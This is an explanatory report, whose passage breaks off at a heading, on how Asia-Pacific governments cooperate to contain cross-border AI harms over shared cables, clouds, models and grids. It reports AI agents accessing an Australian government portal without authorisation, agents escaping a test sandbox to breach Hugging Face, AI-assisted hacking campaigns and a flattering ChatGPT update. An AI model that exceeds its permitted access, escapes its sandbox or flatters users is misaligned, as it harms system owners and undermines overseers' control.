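# Regional cooperation on cross-border AI risks in Asia-Pacific digital infrastructure

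## The shared infrastructure and how an AI failure crosses a border

Regional cooperation on cross-border AI risks is the effort by governments to limit the harm that an AI failure or misuse in one country causes in another. In the Asia-Pacific, it consists of compatible rules, joint tests of AI systems, incident reports, technical response teams and lines of contact between governments for crises. Governments cooperate because countries in the region use the same undersea cables and cloud data centres, some of them trade electricity, and their companies and ministries increasingly rely on AI models that a handful of firms run from abroad.

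Most of this work aims at containment, which means limiting how far harm spreads and how long it lasts once an AI failure or misuse has begun. A government can try to prevent failures in the systems it regulates, but it has little control over a system that a foreign company built, tested and runs in a foreign data centre. If that system goes wrong, the government depends on somebody in another country to notice, tell it and help stop the damage.

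### What the countries share

Undersea fibre-optic cables carry nearly all international data traffic, according to Digital Watch's *Submarine cables keep the global internet running*. The March 2026 world map from TeleGeography (2026), a firm that maps the telecommunications industry, shows 694 cable systems and 1,893 landing stations, counting planned cables as well as working ones. Access to them is very uneven. TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Map 2026* (2026) lists more than 35 systems for Singapore, some not yet in service. Vietnam, with some 100 million people, has five active international cables, all of which cross the South China Sea, as Do Manh Hoang of the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam points out in Labrecque and Nadjibulla's *CSCAP Regional Security Outlook 2026* (2026). TeleGeography's *Building Tomorrow’s Internet* (2026) values the cables due to enter service worldwide from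 2026 to 2029 at over $16 billion.

Many of the cables in effect end at cloud data centres, the buildings full of computers that customers rent over the internet. *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (Nachiappan, 2026) describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as expanding in Southeast Asia, while Huawei and Alibaba hold strong positions there in telecommunications and digital platforms. The three American companies and Meta also account for about 75 per cent of international bandwidth, up from almost nothing in 2010, and take part in more than two-thirds of planned subsea cables, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscalers Dominance of Subsea Cable Capacity to Increase in the AI Era*. Google alone anchors eight new cable systems in the Asia-Pacific. The same company may therefore be behind both a country's cables and its cloud services, even if the country treats them as separate risks.

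AI models are another layer of this infrastructure. When an office worker in Jakarta asks a commercial chatbot a question, the text usually travels to a data centre elsewhere, where the model computes an answer that is sent back. According to Nachiappan, fewer than ten laboratories produce over 80 per cent of the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run a copy locally. Users of these copies don't depend on a foreign data centre, but every copy keeps the original's flaws, and the developer can no longer correct it or switch it off.

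Fewer countries share electricity than any other layer. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines and Australia have no power lines to their neighbours. Such lines, called interconnectors, are common in mainland Southeast Asia. In 2022 Singapore began importing up to 100 megawatts of hydropower from Laos through the grids of Thailand and Malaysia.

### Four ways harm crosses a border

*An agent acts on a foreign system.* An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. When a chatbot errs, a person can decide not to act on its answer, but an agent's error directly affects a computer, which can be anywhere if the agent has internet access. This happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches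 probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*.

In another case, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a US-based company that hosts AI models. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade magazine, cites Bloomberg's finding that the intrusion took hours, where a human would probably have needed weeks. OpenAI had switched off the usual safety guardrails because it meant the models to stay inside an isolated software environment of the kind engineers use for security tests. Once that isolation failed, there was no other barrier between the agents and the open internet. No foreign government had to deal with the consequences because both companies are American, but that was luck, since an internet connection would not have limited the agents to American targets.

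*An attacker uses AI against foreign infrastructure.* Here a person intends the harm and AI makes it faster or cheaper. In August 2026 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced that overseas attackers had struck government agencies in July, combining manual work with AI agents (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026). Taiwan's cyber security institute began sending alerts on 20 July, during the investigation, and the ministry said the agencies had since dealt with the attacks. A day before the announcement, the Israeli security company Dream described what may be the same campaign. Dream said a team of agents spent four days extracting officials' passwords, stealing personnel records from a justice ministry and scanning a nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. Dream would not share its data, so outsiders cannot check how much the agents did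 alone. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep cautioned that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective.

A campaign that researchers at the security company Hunt.io uncovered in June 2026 shows how such an attack can span several jurisdictions. The researchers found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' own logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The attackers, whom the researchers describe as Chinese, had used Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used both to help rework attack code, look for ways around defences and write fraudulent web pages. The attackers took employee data from a Thai government system, and their other targets included a Taiwanese telecoms firm and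 financial companies in Australia. The evidence was therefore in at least four places, and Thai investigators could have reached only the part in Thailand without help.

There have been other cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Chinese actor who used Claude, the company's model, for nearly every type of step in a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a shift in the role of AI "from assistant to orchestrator", based on operations by suspected state groups, criminals and political activists that the company disrupted over six months. Outside the region, The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed five attacks with AI agents. Four of the five succeeded, and two targeted operators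 of critical infrastructure.

Attackers often get in through software flaws, and the number of known flaws grew very quickly in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching code with AI tools, but that is one firm's judgement, and AI is probably not the only cause. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) reports that forecasters at FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, also point to changes in how organisations report flaws.

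Attackers exploit very few of these flaws, and the share they exploit has fallen, so the doubling of recorded flaws does not mean that the danger has doubled. VulnCheck has evidence of exploitation for 1,363 flaws, or about 1.4 per cent of the 2026 total. Cornelißen reports that this share has stayed steady as the total has grown, but VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) shows it falling from 1.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. Flaws that researchers found with AI tools were exploited at about the same rate as the rest, with 14 exploited out of 1,061.

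Because the total number of flaws is growing, a steady share of them still means more exploited flaws. Google's researchers, who count far fewer cases, found 141 flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a monthly pace about two-thirds higher, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner. VulnCheck's median time from the publication of a flaw to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, quoted by Carrier Management, says the average fell from 72 hours to 24. These figures are too far apart to be measuring the same thing, but both are falling. Neighbouring countries that run the same software therefore have less time in which a warning from one can help another.

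*Many countries depend on one component, and it fails.* When several systems fail together because they rely on the same component, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose, for illustration, that two hospitals' booking systems are each down 1 per cent of the time. If the causes are independent, both are down together 0.01 per cent of the time, or less than an hour a year. If both fail only when a cloud service they share fails, they are down together 1 per cent of the time, or more than three days a year. Buying the second system from a different vendor does not help if that vendor rents from the same cloud or uses the same AI model, and the hospital may have no way of knowing.

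Cloud outages already cross borders. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres interrupted services in many countries. A model can also fail while it is still running. If its developer releases an update that makes it worse at some task, or someone discovers a prompt that defeats its safeguards, users in every country have the same problem on the same day. A mild case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model had begun to flatter its users. A serious case, in which banks or hospitals in several countries make the same bad decisions because of the same faulty model, remains hypothetical. It would also be harder to spot than an outage because nothing would stop working.

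*An AI-assisted control system disturbs a connected neighbour.* On an alternating-current grid, supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Suppose an operator relies on an AI tool to forecast demand and schedule power stations, and the tool badly underestimates one evening's demand. Power flows in from the neighbouring country to fill the gap. If the flow exceeds what the interconnector can carry, protective equipment disconnects the line, suddenly leaving the importing country with too little power and the exporting country with too much. Operators hold reserves for this, so one bad forecast should not cause a blackout. The risk is greater if the tool keeps making errors while its operators trust it, or if both countries use the same tool.

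This scenario is also still hypothetical. The nearest precedent involved conventional software. In August 2003, a fault in an alarm system left controllers at an Ohio utility unaware that their lines were failing, and the blackout that followed spread into Canada. A software failure in one control room can therefore cut power in another country.

### What cooperation has to do

Governments that want to contain such harm have three jobs to do together: agree rules, check systems, and respond when something goes wrong.

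Agreeing on rules means settling what the developers and operators of AI systems must do, in terms similar enough that a company can comply in several countries at once. It also means agreeing on definitions. Official definitions of an AI incident differ, though most cover an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts beyond its permissions. If an agent goes through a foreign government's files without permission but damages nothing, that may not count as an incident under a definition limited to harm. Two governments that disagree on whether it counts will also disagree on whether one was obliged to warn the other.

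Checking an AI system means testing it and documenting the results so that outsiders have grounds to trust claims about it. Few countries have the staff and computing power to test a frontier model, which is the argument for sharing the work. Checks can catch an unreliable forecasting tool before it reaches a control room, but they do less against an attacker who uses a model that passed its tests to attack someone else's network. The Hugging Face breach also shows that harm can start in the test environment itself.

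The response to an incident begins with whoever notices it first, which depends on the kind of incident. If an AI agent does something it wasn't meant to do, its developer may hold the only full record of what it did. The victim of an attack sees the intrusion, while the AI company may see the instructions the attacker typed. A cloud provider can often tell that a fault is its own while its customers are still checking their equipment. Grid operators on both sides of a border notice a disturbance within seconds but may need weeks to find the cause. In each case, the people who know what happened can be in a different country from the people at risk, and containment depends on how quickly the information reaches them.

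The value of a warning also depends on whether the recipient believes it. Writing about military networks in Labrecque and Nadjibulla's volume, Umi Ariga of the Japan Institute of International Affairs notes that an odd signal may come from a malfunction, natural interference or deliberate manipulation, and that leaders under time pressure may act before they know which. The same doubt could arise over a civilian power grid or a government database. A government whose company caused an accident therefore has its own reason to say so early.

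The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is one of several bodies that already do parts of this work. It has 11 members and decides by consensus, so a single reluctant member can hold up a common rule. Nachiappan calls its approach to AI soft law, meaning guidance that leaves room for members with very different capacities.

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum of 21 economies, including the United States and China. According to *What Should the World's Digital Rulebook Look Like?* (Cowhey, 2025), its members account for 40 per cent of the world's people and 60 per cent of its economy. APEC's commitments are not binding, but it is one of the few places where American and Chinese officials discuss digital rules with the rest of the region present.

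Australia, India, Japan and the United States make up the Quad, which has no treaty or permanent secretariat. Its members cooperate on maritime security, cyber security and undersea cables. China regards the group as directed against it.

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) receive reports of cyber incidents and coordinate the technical response, usually for a single country. Their engineers contact one another directly, so a warning about a flaw or an intrusion can reach another country before any minister hears of it.

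## What governments in the region want, and where they disagree

Most governments in the Asia-Pacific are more eager to use AI than to restrain it. Nachiappan and Dandy Rafitrandi observe in the opening essay of Nachiappan's volume that Southeast Asian governments generally don't try to build frontier models. They want AI to raise productivity, improve public services and attract investment, and their policy debates focus less on the disruption it may cause. A plan to contain cross-border harm therefore competes with industrial policy for money and attention. Several disputes that have little to do with AI safety also stand in its way.

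### National laws and aims

Of the nine governments compared here, only those of Japan, South Korea and Vietnam have a general AI law.

| Country | Binding AI law, late 2026 | Main stated aim | Duties that bear on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal law; California and New York passed laws on frontier developers in 2025 | Keep the technological lead; growth before strict regulation | Cable licensing that excludes companies linked to foreign adversaries |
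| China | No single law, but binding rules on generative AI, labelling and human-like chatbots | Modernise the economy, with AI as a strategic technology | Operators of critical systems must store personal and important data in China |
| Japan | Yes, since 2025, without penalties | Promote research and use | Government screens key equipment before operators of core infrastructure install it |
| South Korea | Yes, in force since January 2026 | Support the industry and build public trust | Risk management and human oversight for AI in energy, drinking water and other sensitive areas |
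| India | No | Spread AI through the economy under existing laws | Organisations must report cyber incidents to the national CERT within six hours |
| Australia | No; bill promised for early 2027 | Keep humans in control of AI | Owners of critical infrastructure must manage risks and report serious cyber incidents |
| Singapore | No; guidance is voluntary | Be a trusted global AI hub | Cyber security duties for critical systems; a digital infrastructure bill at the consultation stage in July 2026 |
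| Vietnam | Yes, in force since March 2026 | Build national capability and keep strategic autonomy | New cyber security law in force since July 2026; data security law in draft |
| Indonesia | No; presidential regulation in draft in July 2026 | Use AI for development and state capacity | Public bodies must generally keep their data in Indonesia |

The three general laws differ considerably in how strict they are. Japan's lets the government investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, but relies on companies to cooperate. South Korea's AI Basic Act allows fines of up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), though the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. It also requires large foreign providers to name a representative in the country, which gives Korean officials a local contact. Vietnam's law sorts AI systems by risk. Hoàng Minh, a deputy minister of science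 and technology, presented it to other governments as part of a framework for safe and responsible development, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Le Vietnam s'engage avec la Chine et l'ASEAN* (2026).

Other governments may follow Vietnam towards binding rules. Indo-Pacific Studies Center's *Technology & Digital Competition* (2026) suggests that Southeast Asia may be moving from ethical guidelines to enforceable data law. The evidence is thin, since Indonesia's regulation was still a draft and Singapore's latest guidelines on generative AI are explicitly non-binding. Australia's bill would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and maintain security controls throughout development, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026).

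Most of the infrastructure duties in the table come from laws on cyber security, data and equipment, which different agencies usually enforce. If an AI agent damaged a power company's systems, a cyber or energy agency would probably be in charge, and its officials may have had no part in writing the country's AI rules. A foreign government with a warning would need to know which office to contact.

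The United States has asked its partners to regulate AI lightly. In June 2026 it published a declaration whose signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Fortune's *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (2026) lists Japan, Australia and South Korea among the 35 signatories. South Korea already had a binding AI law when it signed, and Australia has since promised one. The declaration has no legal force, so neither country has broken a legal commitment, but an American company that objected to an Australian evaluation could still cite it.

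### Rivalry over chips

Developers train frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, arguing that they could help the Chinese military. The dispute intensified again in the autumn of 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi were warm towards each other when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disagreement over chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

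Washington also rewards partners with access to chips. The Indo-Pacific Studies Center reports that in July Washington moved the United Arab Emirates into a group of countries whose approved companies can import advanced Nvidia and AMD chips without a licence. Such decisions depend on whether American officials trust the buyer to keep the hardware out of Chinese hands. Taiwan was investigating alleged illegal exports to China of servers containing Nvidia chips, though the Center has low confidence in that report.

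American and Chinese officials can still discuss accidents despite the chip controls, but the controls make technical cooperation harder. If laboratories in both countries agreed to test how well their models find software flaws, the results would help each side judge the danger. They would also show each side how capable the other's models are, and perhaps how well its developers cope without the best chips. Each government would therefore have a reason to withhold its strongest model, so the tests might leave out the models most likely to cause serious harm.

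Earlier meetings in 2026 had produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, but the November meeting publicly added little. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin issued a joint declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points concern reform of the United Nations, petroleum supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, and it does not mention AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, which could build trust for the harder ones.

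### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States formed the Pax Silica coalition in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. The coalition grew from seven founding signatories to 24 by June 2026 (Simanjuntak, 2026, *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica*). On 15 November, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

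The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration promise to work together to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technology includes software, materials and knowledge as well as goods, and critical infrastructure includes communications, energy networks, ports and digital platforms. The signatories acknowledge that the disruption or hostile control of such systems could damage essential services. They also propose five working groups, and the one on security and resilience could in time be used to exchange warnings about AI incidents.

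For now the declaration is mostly a statement of intent. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the declaration leaves open how the signatories will carry out their commitments. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but that does not mean Congress has appropriated the money. The fund was announced as support for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, so even if the money arrives, it may do nothing for incident response.

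The declaration refers to economic coercion, non-market practices and unauthorised transfers of technology without naming China, but Chinese commentators had no doubt that it meant China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" and argues that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation. The signatories would answer that China has itself used supplies as leverage. According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), Beijing retaliated in the tariff war that Trump began in 2025 by restricting critical minerals, over which it has a near-monopoly.

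Counting knowledge as a sensitive technology could hinder containment. A full account of how an AI agent escaped from a test environment would help other countries guard against a repeat, but it might also help a rival build a more capable agent. Officials in Tokyo or Canberra who had promised to protect such knowledge might hesitate to send the account to Beijing, or to a third country that could pass it on.

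### What China offers

China has built a separate intergovernmental organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Russia among the founders. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts 12 Asian and 10 African members, along with Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and others. Le Courrier du Vietnam reports that Vietnam also signed.

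WAICO has the broad published aims of promoting international cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing, which gave it some standing outside China's circle of partners. It is uncertain whether WAICO will do any practical work. The Indo-Pacific Studies Center suggests watching whether enough founders ratify the agreement, who pays for the secretariat, and whether a technical working group meets within a year.

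The China-ASEAN ministerial roundtable on AI, held in Nanning on 17 September, came closer to addressing how to contain AI risks. Officials, companies, research institutes and banks discussed risk prevention and joint research on AI ethics and safety, and they launched a China-ASEAN working group on data under the World Data Organization. Speaking for Vietnam, Hoàng Minh proposed that China and ASEAN exchange experience of AI policy, cooperate on testing and evaluating AI safety, and train more people. Vietnam's conditions for the cooperation on testing were that tests take account of local languages and cultures and that the partners protect data.

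Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made ASEAN a similar offer two months later, in a digital package that includes work on AI safety standards. The Queenslander found that the package gave little detail about funding. Southeast Asian governments can get help with testing from either China or Australia, and Vietnam could ask Australia for the same things it asked of China in Nanning.

Each of the nine governments in the table has nevertheless joined only one of the two camps. Six signed the San Francisco Declaration, and the other three, China, Indonesia and Vietnam, signed the WAICO agreement. As of August 2026, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, according to The Jerusalem Post.

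### Sovereignty and the ASEAN consensus rule

In an incident, sovereignty affects practical matters such as who may see a server's logs. Investigators need the logs to work out what an AI agent did, but the logs may contain citizens' personal data or details of a government network, and the law may forbid their export. Vietnam is drafting a data security law with four classes of data, so an official who wanted to help a foreign investigator would first have to determine each file's class. Hoàng Minh told the Nanning meeting that Vietnam would cooperate on the basis of respect for each country's sovereignty and laws.

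Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and wants countries to rely on strong partnerships with the United States instead. That argument was weakened in June 2026, when the US government cited national security to restrict foreign access, without warning, to Fable and Mythos 5, at the time Anthropic's most advanced models. It later reversed the decision, but Simanjuntak reports that India sought assurances against a repeat and that European leaders cited the episode as a reason to depend less on American models. China could do the same to its own customers, since in August it was considering limits on overseas access to some of its leading models.

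ASEAN's consensus rule protects its members' sovereignty but can also cause deadlock. The best-known case came in July 2012, when the Philippines and Vietnam wanted the foreign ministers' joint statement to mention disputes in the South China Sea, and Cambodia, which held the chair, refused. For the first time in ASEAN's 45 years, the ministers issued no joint statement. If AI agents that seemed to come from China attacked a member's government, ASEAN could deadlock in the same way over whom to blame, or whether to blame anyone.

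The members' attitudes to the great powers differ widely. When a 2026 survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asked respondents which side they would take if they had to choose, 76.8 per cent in the Philippines picked the United States, while 66.3 per cent in Singapore picked China. The share picking China in Singapore was up from 47.1 per cent a year earlier, a change Simanjuntak attributes partly to anxiety about American tariffs. Singapore's government nevertheless belongs to Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, so public opinion does not reliably predict what a government will sign.

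Consensus also has advantages. Jose Miguelito Enriquez argues in Nachiappan's volume that ASEAN's soft law can reduce the differences between national rules. A voluntary text is also easier for Vietnam and the Philippines to accept together. If all members agree, ASEAN's charter allows some of them to carry out economic commitments while others wait, an arrangement known as "ASEAN minus X". This might cover parts of DEFA, the regional digital trade agreement, but would be hard to apply to a security crisis.

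### Unequal technical capacity

Nachiappan and Rafitrandi report that the United States attracted nearly $286 billion of private AI investment in 2025, while most Malaysian businesses are still at a basic level of digitalisation. Fitriani and Pieter Pandie find that responsibility for AI in Indonesia is scattered among institutions and that domestic technical capacity is limited. Malaysia and Indonesia are among the larger economies of Southeast Asia, and Laos, Timor-Leste and the Pacific island states have far fewer specialists.

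In November 2022, a cyberattack on Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people, disabled the government's email, websites and many public services for about a month. Civil servants went back to pen and paper or used private email accounts, and Australia sent specialists to help rebuild the network. The attack did not need AI. If AI now lets attackers do in hours what used to take weeks, a small government like Vanuatu's would have even less chance of responding in time on its own.

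A small state may also be unable to use the warnings it gets. To act on a technical alert from Singapore or Tokyo, it needs someone who knows which systems run the affected software and has the authority to disconnect them. A shared rule requiring a detailed report within hours would be routine for Singapore but perhaps impossible for Tuvalu, which has around 10,000 people. If the rule made no allowance for this, small states would either stay outside it or sign it and fail to comply.

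No Pacific island state belongs to ASEAN, and Papua New Guinea is the only one in APEC. The others would have to hear about an AI incident from the Pacific Islands Forum, a CERT or a friendly government. Often that government is Australia's, which has confirmed a digital connectivity programme with Papua New Guinea. The Indo-Pacific Studies Center describes a contest among outside powers to provide digital infrastructure in the region. A small state can get technical help from one of these powers, but that power's engineers then see inside its networks, which makes the choice of partner political.

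### Taiwan's exclusion

China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and opposes Taiwan's membership of organisations of states. Taiwan therefore has no seat at the United Nations or in its specialised agencies, including the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates international telecommunications. It lost its place in Interpol, the international police organisation, when China joined in 1984. Since then, Taiwanese police have had no direct access to Interpol's secure network and have had to get its information through other countries, which takes time.

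Taiwan's exclusion matters because it is a frequent target of attacks that other countries need to know about. The AI-assisted campaign against its government agencies in July 2026 could have given neighbours an early view of methods they may soon face. Taiwan could share what it learned with friendly governments one at a time, but not in a UN body or an ASEAN meeting. It could also miss warnings from others. If a widely used AI model began to fail, Taiwan's hospitals and chip factories would be as exposed as anyone's, but a UN-based warning system would have no official contact there. A long stoppage at TSMC would soon affect Nvidia's customers in every country.

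Taiwan belongs to APEC under the name Chinese Taipei, and its computer emergency response teams (CERTs) belong to APCERT, the Asia-Pacific association of CERTs. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists it as a participant in that coalition, although it is not among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. These arrangements let engineers and trade officials talk, but they do less to help ministers talk, because most governments in the region have no diplomatic relations with Taipei and will consider Beijing's reaction before taking a call.

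### Secrecy about security

The Japanese telecoms company KDDI confirmed on 7 July 2026 that attackers had broken into an email system serving six Japanese internet providers. They reportedly got in through an unknown flaw in another company's software, but by the end of the month no one had publicly named the flaw or the software's maker. The Indo-Pacific Studies Center has low confidence in its source for this case. If the account is right, a provider in Manila or Bangkok using the same email software could not have learned from the case that its own customers were at risk.

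Governments and companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information about security flaws and attacks. Disclosing a flaw before a fix exists shows other attackers where to look, and a company may fear lawsuits. Governments also have reasons they seldom discuss. Their intelligence agencies collect flaws for their own use, and an agency that discloses how it detected an intruder may lose the ability to do it again. AI makes governments' reluctance to share worse, because a model that finds flaws is useful for both defence and espionage, and a government that warns its neighbours about such a model may be revealing what its own agencies can do.

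The June restrictions on Anthropic's models showed that secrecy delays warnings even between allies. A partner that suddenly loses access to a model on security grounds cannot tell whether the American government has discovered a dangerous fault, feared theft or changed its trade policy. A hospital or bank that relies on the model would need to respond differently in each case. Simanjuntak suggests that ASEAN members could jointly ask Washington to guarantee advance notice of such restrictions. This would be a modest request, and the United States could grant it without explaining its intelligence.

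### Working with both powers, or choosing

Smaller states have good reasons to work with both powers. Malaysia has welcomed both American cloud companies and Huawei, as Farlina Said describes in Nachiappan's volume. Indonesia signed a trade agreement with the United States in February 2026 and became a founder of WAICO five months later. Simanjuntak finds that most of Southeast Asia considers bilateral deals safer than joining Pax Silica, because they offer investment and market access without formal alignment. ASEAN as a group also works with both powers. In July the Quad's foreign ministers met in Manila and issued a statement on cooperation with ASEAN that covered cyber coordination, and in September ASEAN officials went to Nanning in China.

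The argument is stronger still for containment. Indonesia's telecoms networks rely heavily on Huawei and its AI services on American clouds, so it needs to hear from engineers in both China and the United States when something fails. Even Pax Silica members are in this position, since a cable that China Mobile reportedly opened in July connects Hainan and Hong Kong with Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines. Having suppliers from both countries offers less protection than it seems to, because if Huawei runs the network and Amazon runs the cloud, a failure of either can stop the same public service.

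The main evidence that these states will have to choose is a draft State Department letter that Reuters saw in August 2026. The undated draft, addressed to the 35 signatories of the June declaration, said they could not belong to both Pax Silica and competing initiatives. An American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the text would change first, according to The Jerusalem Post.

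Technical rules could force a choice even without a letter. According to a media report that the Indo-Pacific Studies Center rates as low-confidence, an American order of 22 July bars new devices from the US market if they contain certain components from Huawei or six other Chinese companies. A factory in Vietnam or Malaysia that sells to American customers would then have to find other components, regardless of what its government had signed.

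On present evidence, the case for working with both the United States and China is stronger, at least outside Pax Silica. The penalty in the draft letter is exclusion from the coalition, which is a weak threat to Southeast Asian governments that never joined. Only Singapore and the Philippines had joined by mid-2026, and the letter could make those two wary of joint tests or incident exercises with Chinese bodies. Taking sides also loses governments votes at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The group behind an earlier protest objected that the country's minerals would serve "foreign corporations and imperialist powers".

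### Which disagreements block cooperation

A first warning about an AI incident need only identify the misbehaving system and what the recipient should disconnect or watch. Two governments can exchange such warnings even if they disagree about export controls, ethics and how to regulate developers. Differences between national AI laws therefore affect how governments cooperate more than whether they do. The same is true of unequal capacity, provided somebody helps the weaker states act on the warnings. ASEAN's consensus rule pushes it towards voluntary arrangements, which is a serious limit if a member has something to hide but matters less when all 11 members want the same cloud service restored.

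The rivalry between the United States and China blocks some forms of cooperation. Neither is likely to let the other examine its strongest models, so a regional testing scheme that needed both would not start. A warning channel would require much less from them. Even as they left the chip dispute unresolved, the two countries committed on the same day, with Russia, to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

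Taiwan cannot join any organisation that admits only states and includes China, however the agreement is worded. Governments can include it only through bodies with looser membership rules. Secrecy is harder to predict because it depends on who holds the evidence. A cloud company that has caused an outage faces customers demanding an explanation, but an intelligence agency that has observed an AI-assisted intrusion may decide not to tell neighbouring countries.

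## Making different national AI rules work together

A company that sells the same AI system in Singapore, Vietnam and South Korea has to deal with three sets of AI rules, two of them binding. Other digital rules also differ. *What is Asean's Defa, and what is in it for Singapore businesses?* (Yeo, 2026) notes that each ASEAN country has its own requirements for transferring customer data, accepting electronic documents and taking online payments. *The Two-Trillion-Dollar Question* (Rafitrandi and Setiawan, 2026) cites an estimate that incompatible digital rules cost companies in the region $15–20 billion a year. The estimate comes from a lobby group for technology firms, which has a reason to give a high figure.

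Incompatible rules also make AI failures harder to contain. If an AI system fails in Malaysia, regulators in Thailand may already have a file on the same system, but one compiled to answer different questions. Governments can narrow such differences with four instruments, in rising order of commitment: shared voluntary guidance, crosswalks between national frameworks, trade agreements with AI clauses, and mutual recognition.

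### Shared voluntary guidance

A government that endorses shared guidance agrees to recommend a common text to its companies and agencies, but it doesn't have to change any law. The main example in the region is the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed in February 2024. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability. It doesn't cover military uses.

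The practical part of the guide covers how a company should run its AI systems. For instance, the company decides how closely people should supervise a system based on how likely and how severe any harm would be. A person might approve every decision, step in only when something looks wrong, or leave the system to act alone. A lender operating in Malaysia and Thailand can use the guide's risk assessment template in both countries, so its two offices at least ask the same questions.

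In January 2025 the ministers added a supplement on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or computer code. It covers nine areas, including testing, security and incident reporting. The advice on incident reporting comes closest to containment, but it does not require a developer to warn a foreign government or a government to pass on a warning.

ASEAN's political statements reflect its members' enthusiasm for AI. The *Ha Noi Digital Declaration*, which ASEAN's digital ministers adopted in January 2026, describes AI as "a key enabler" of the region's digital future and commits members to a new digital masterplan.

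APEC's work on AI is also voluntary. In November 2025 its leaders, meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, endorsed an APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, and both the United States and China agreed to the text. The initiative is mostly about innovation, skills and investment in infrastructure. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) identifies APEC's preferred tools for dealing with biased algorithms as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and policy prototyping, in which officials try out a draft rule before adopting it. Neither tool changes what a company does until its own government sets up a sandbox or adopts the rule.

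ASEAN's guidance fails when following it becomes expensive. For example, a lender can dismiss its human reviewers if it finds them too costly, without breaking any ASEAN rule. The guidance also loses force when a member passes its own law, as Vietnam has done, because companies there must follow the law wherever the two differ.

### Crosswalks

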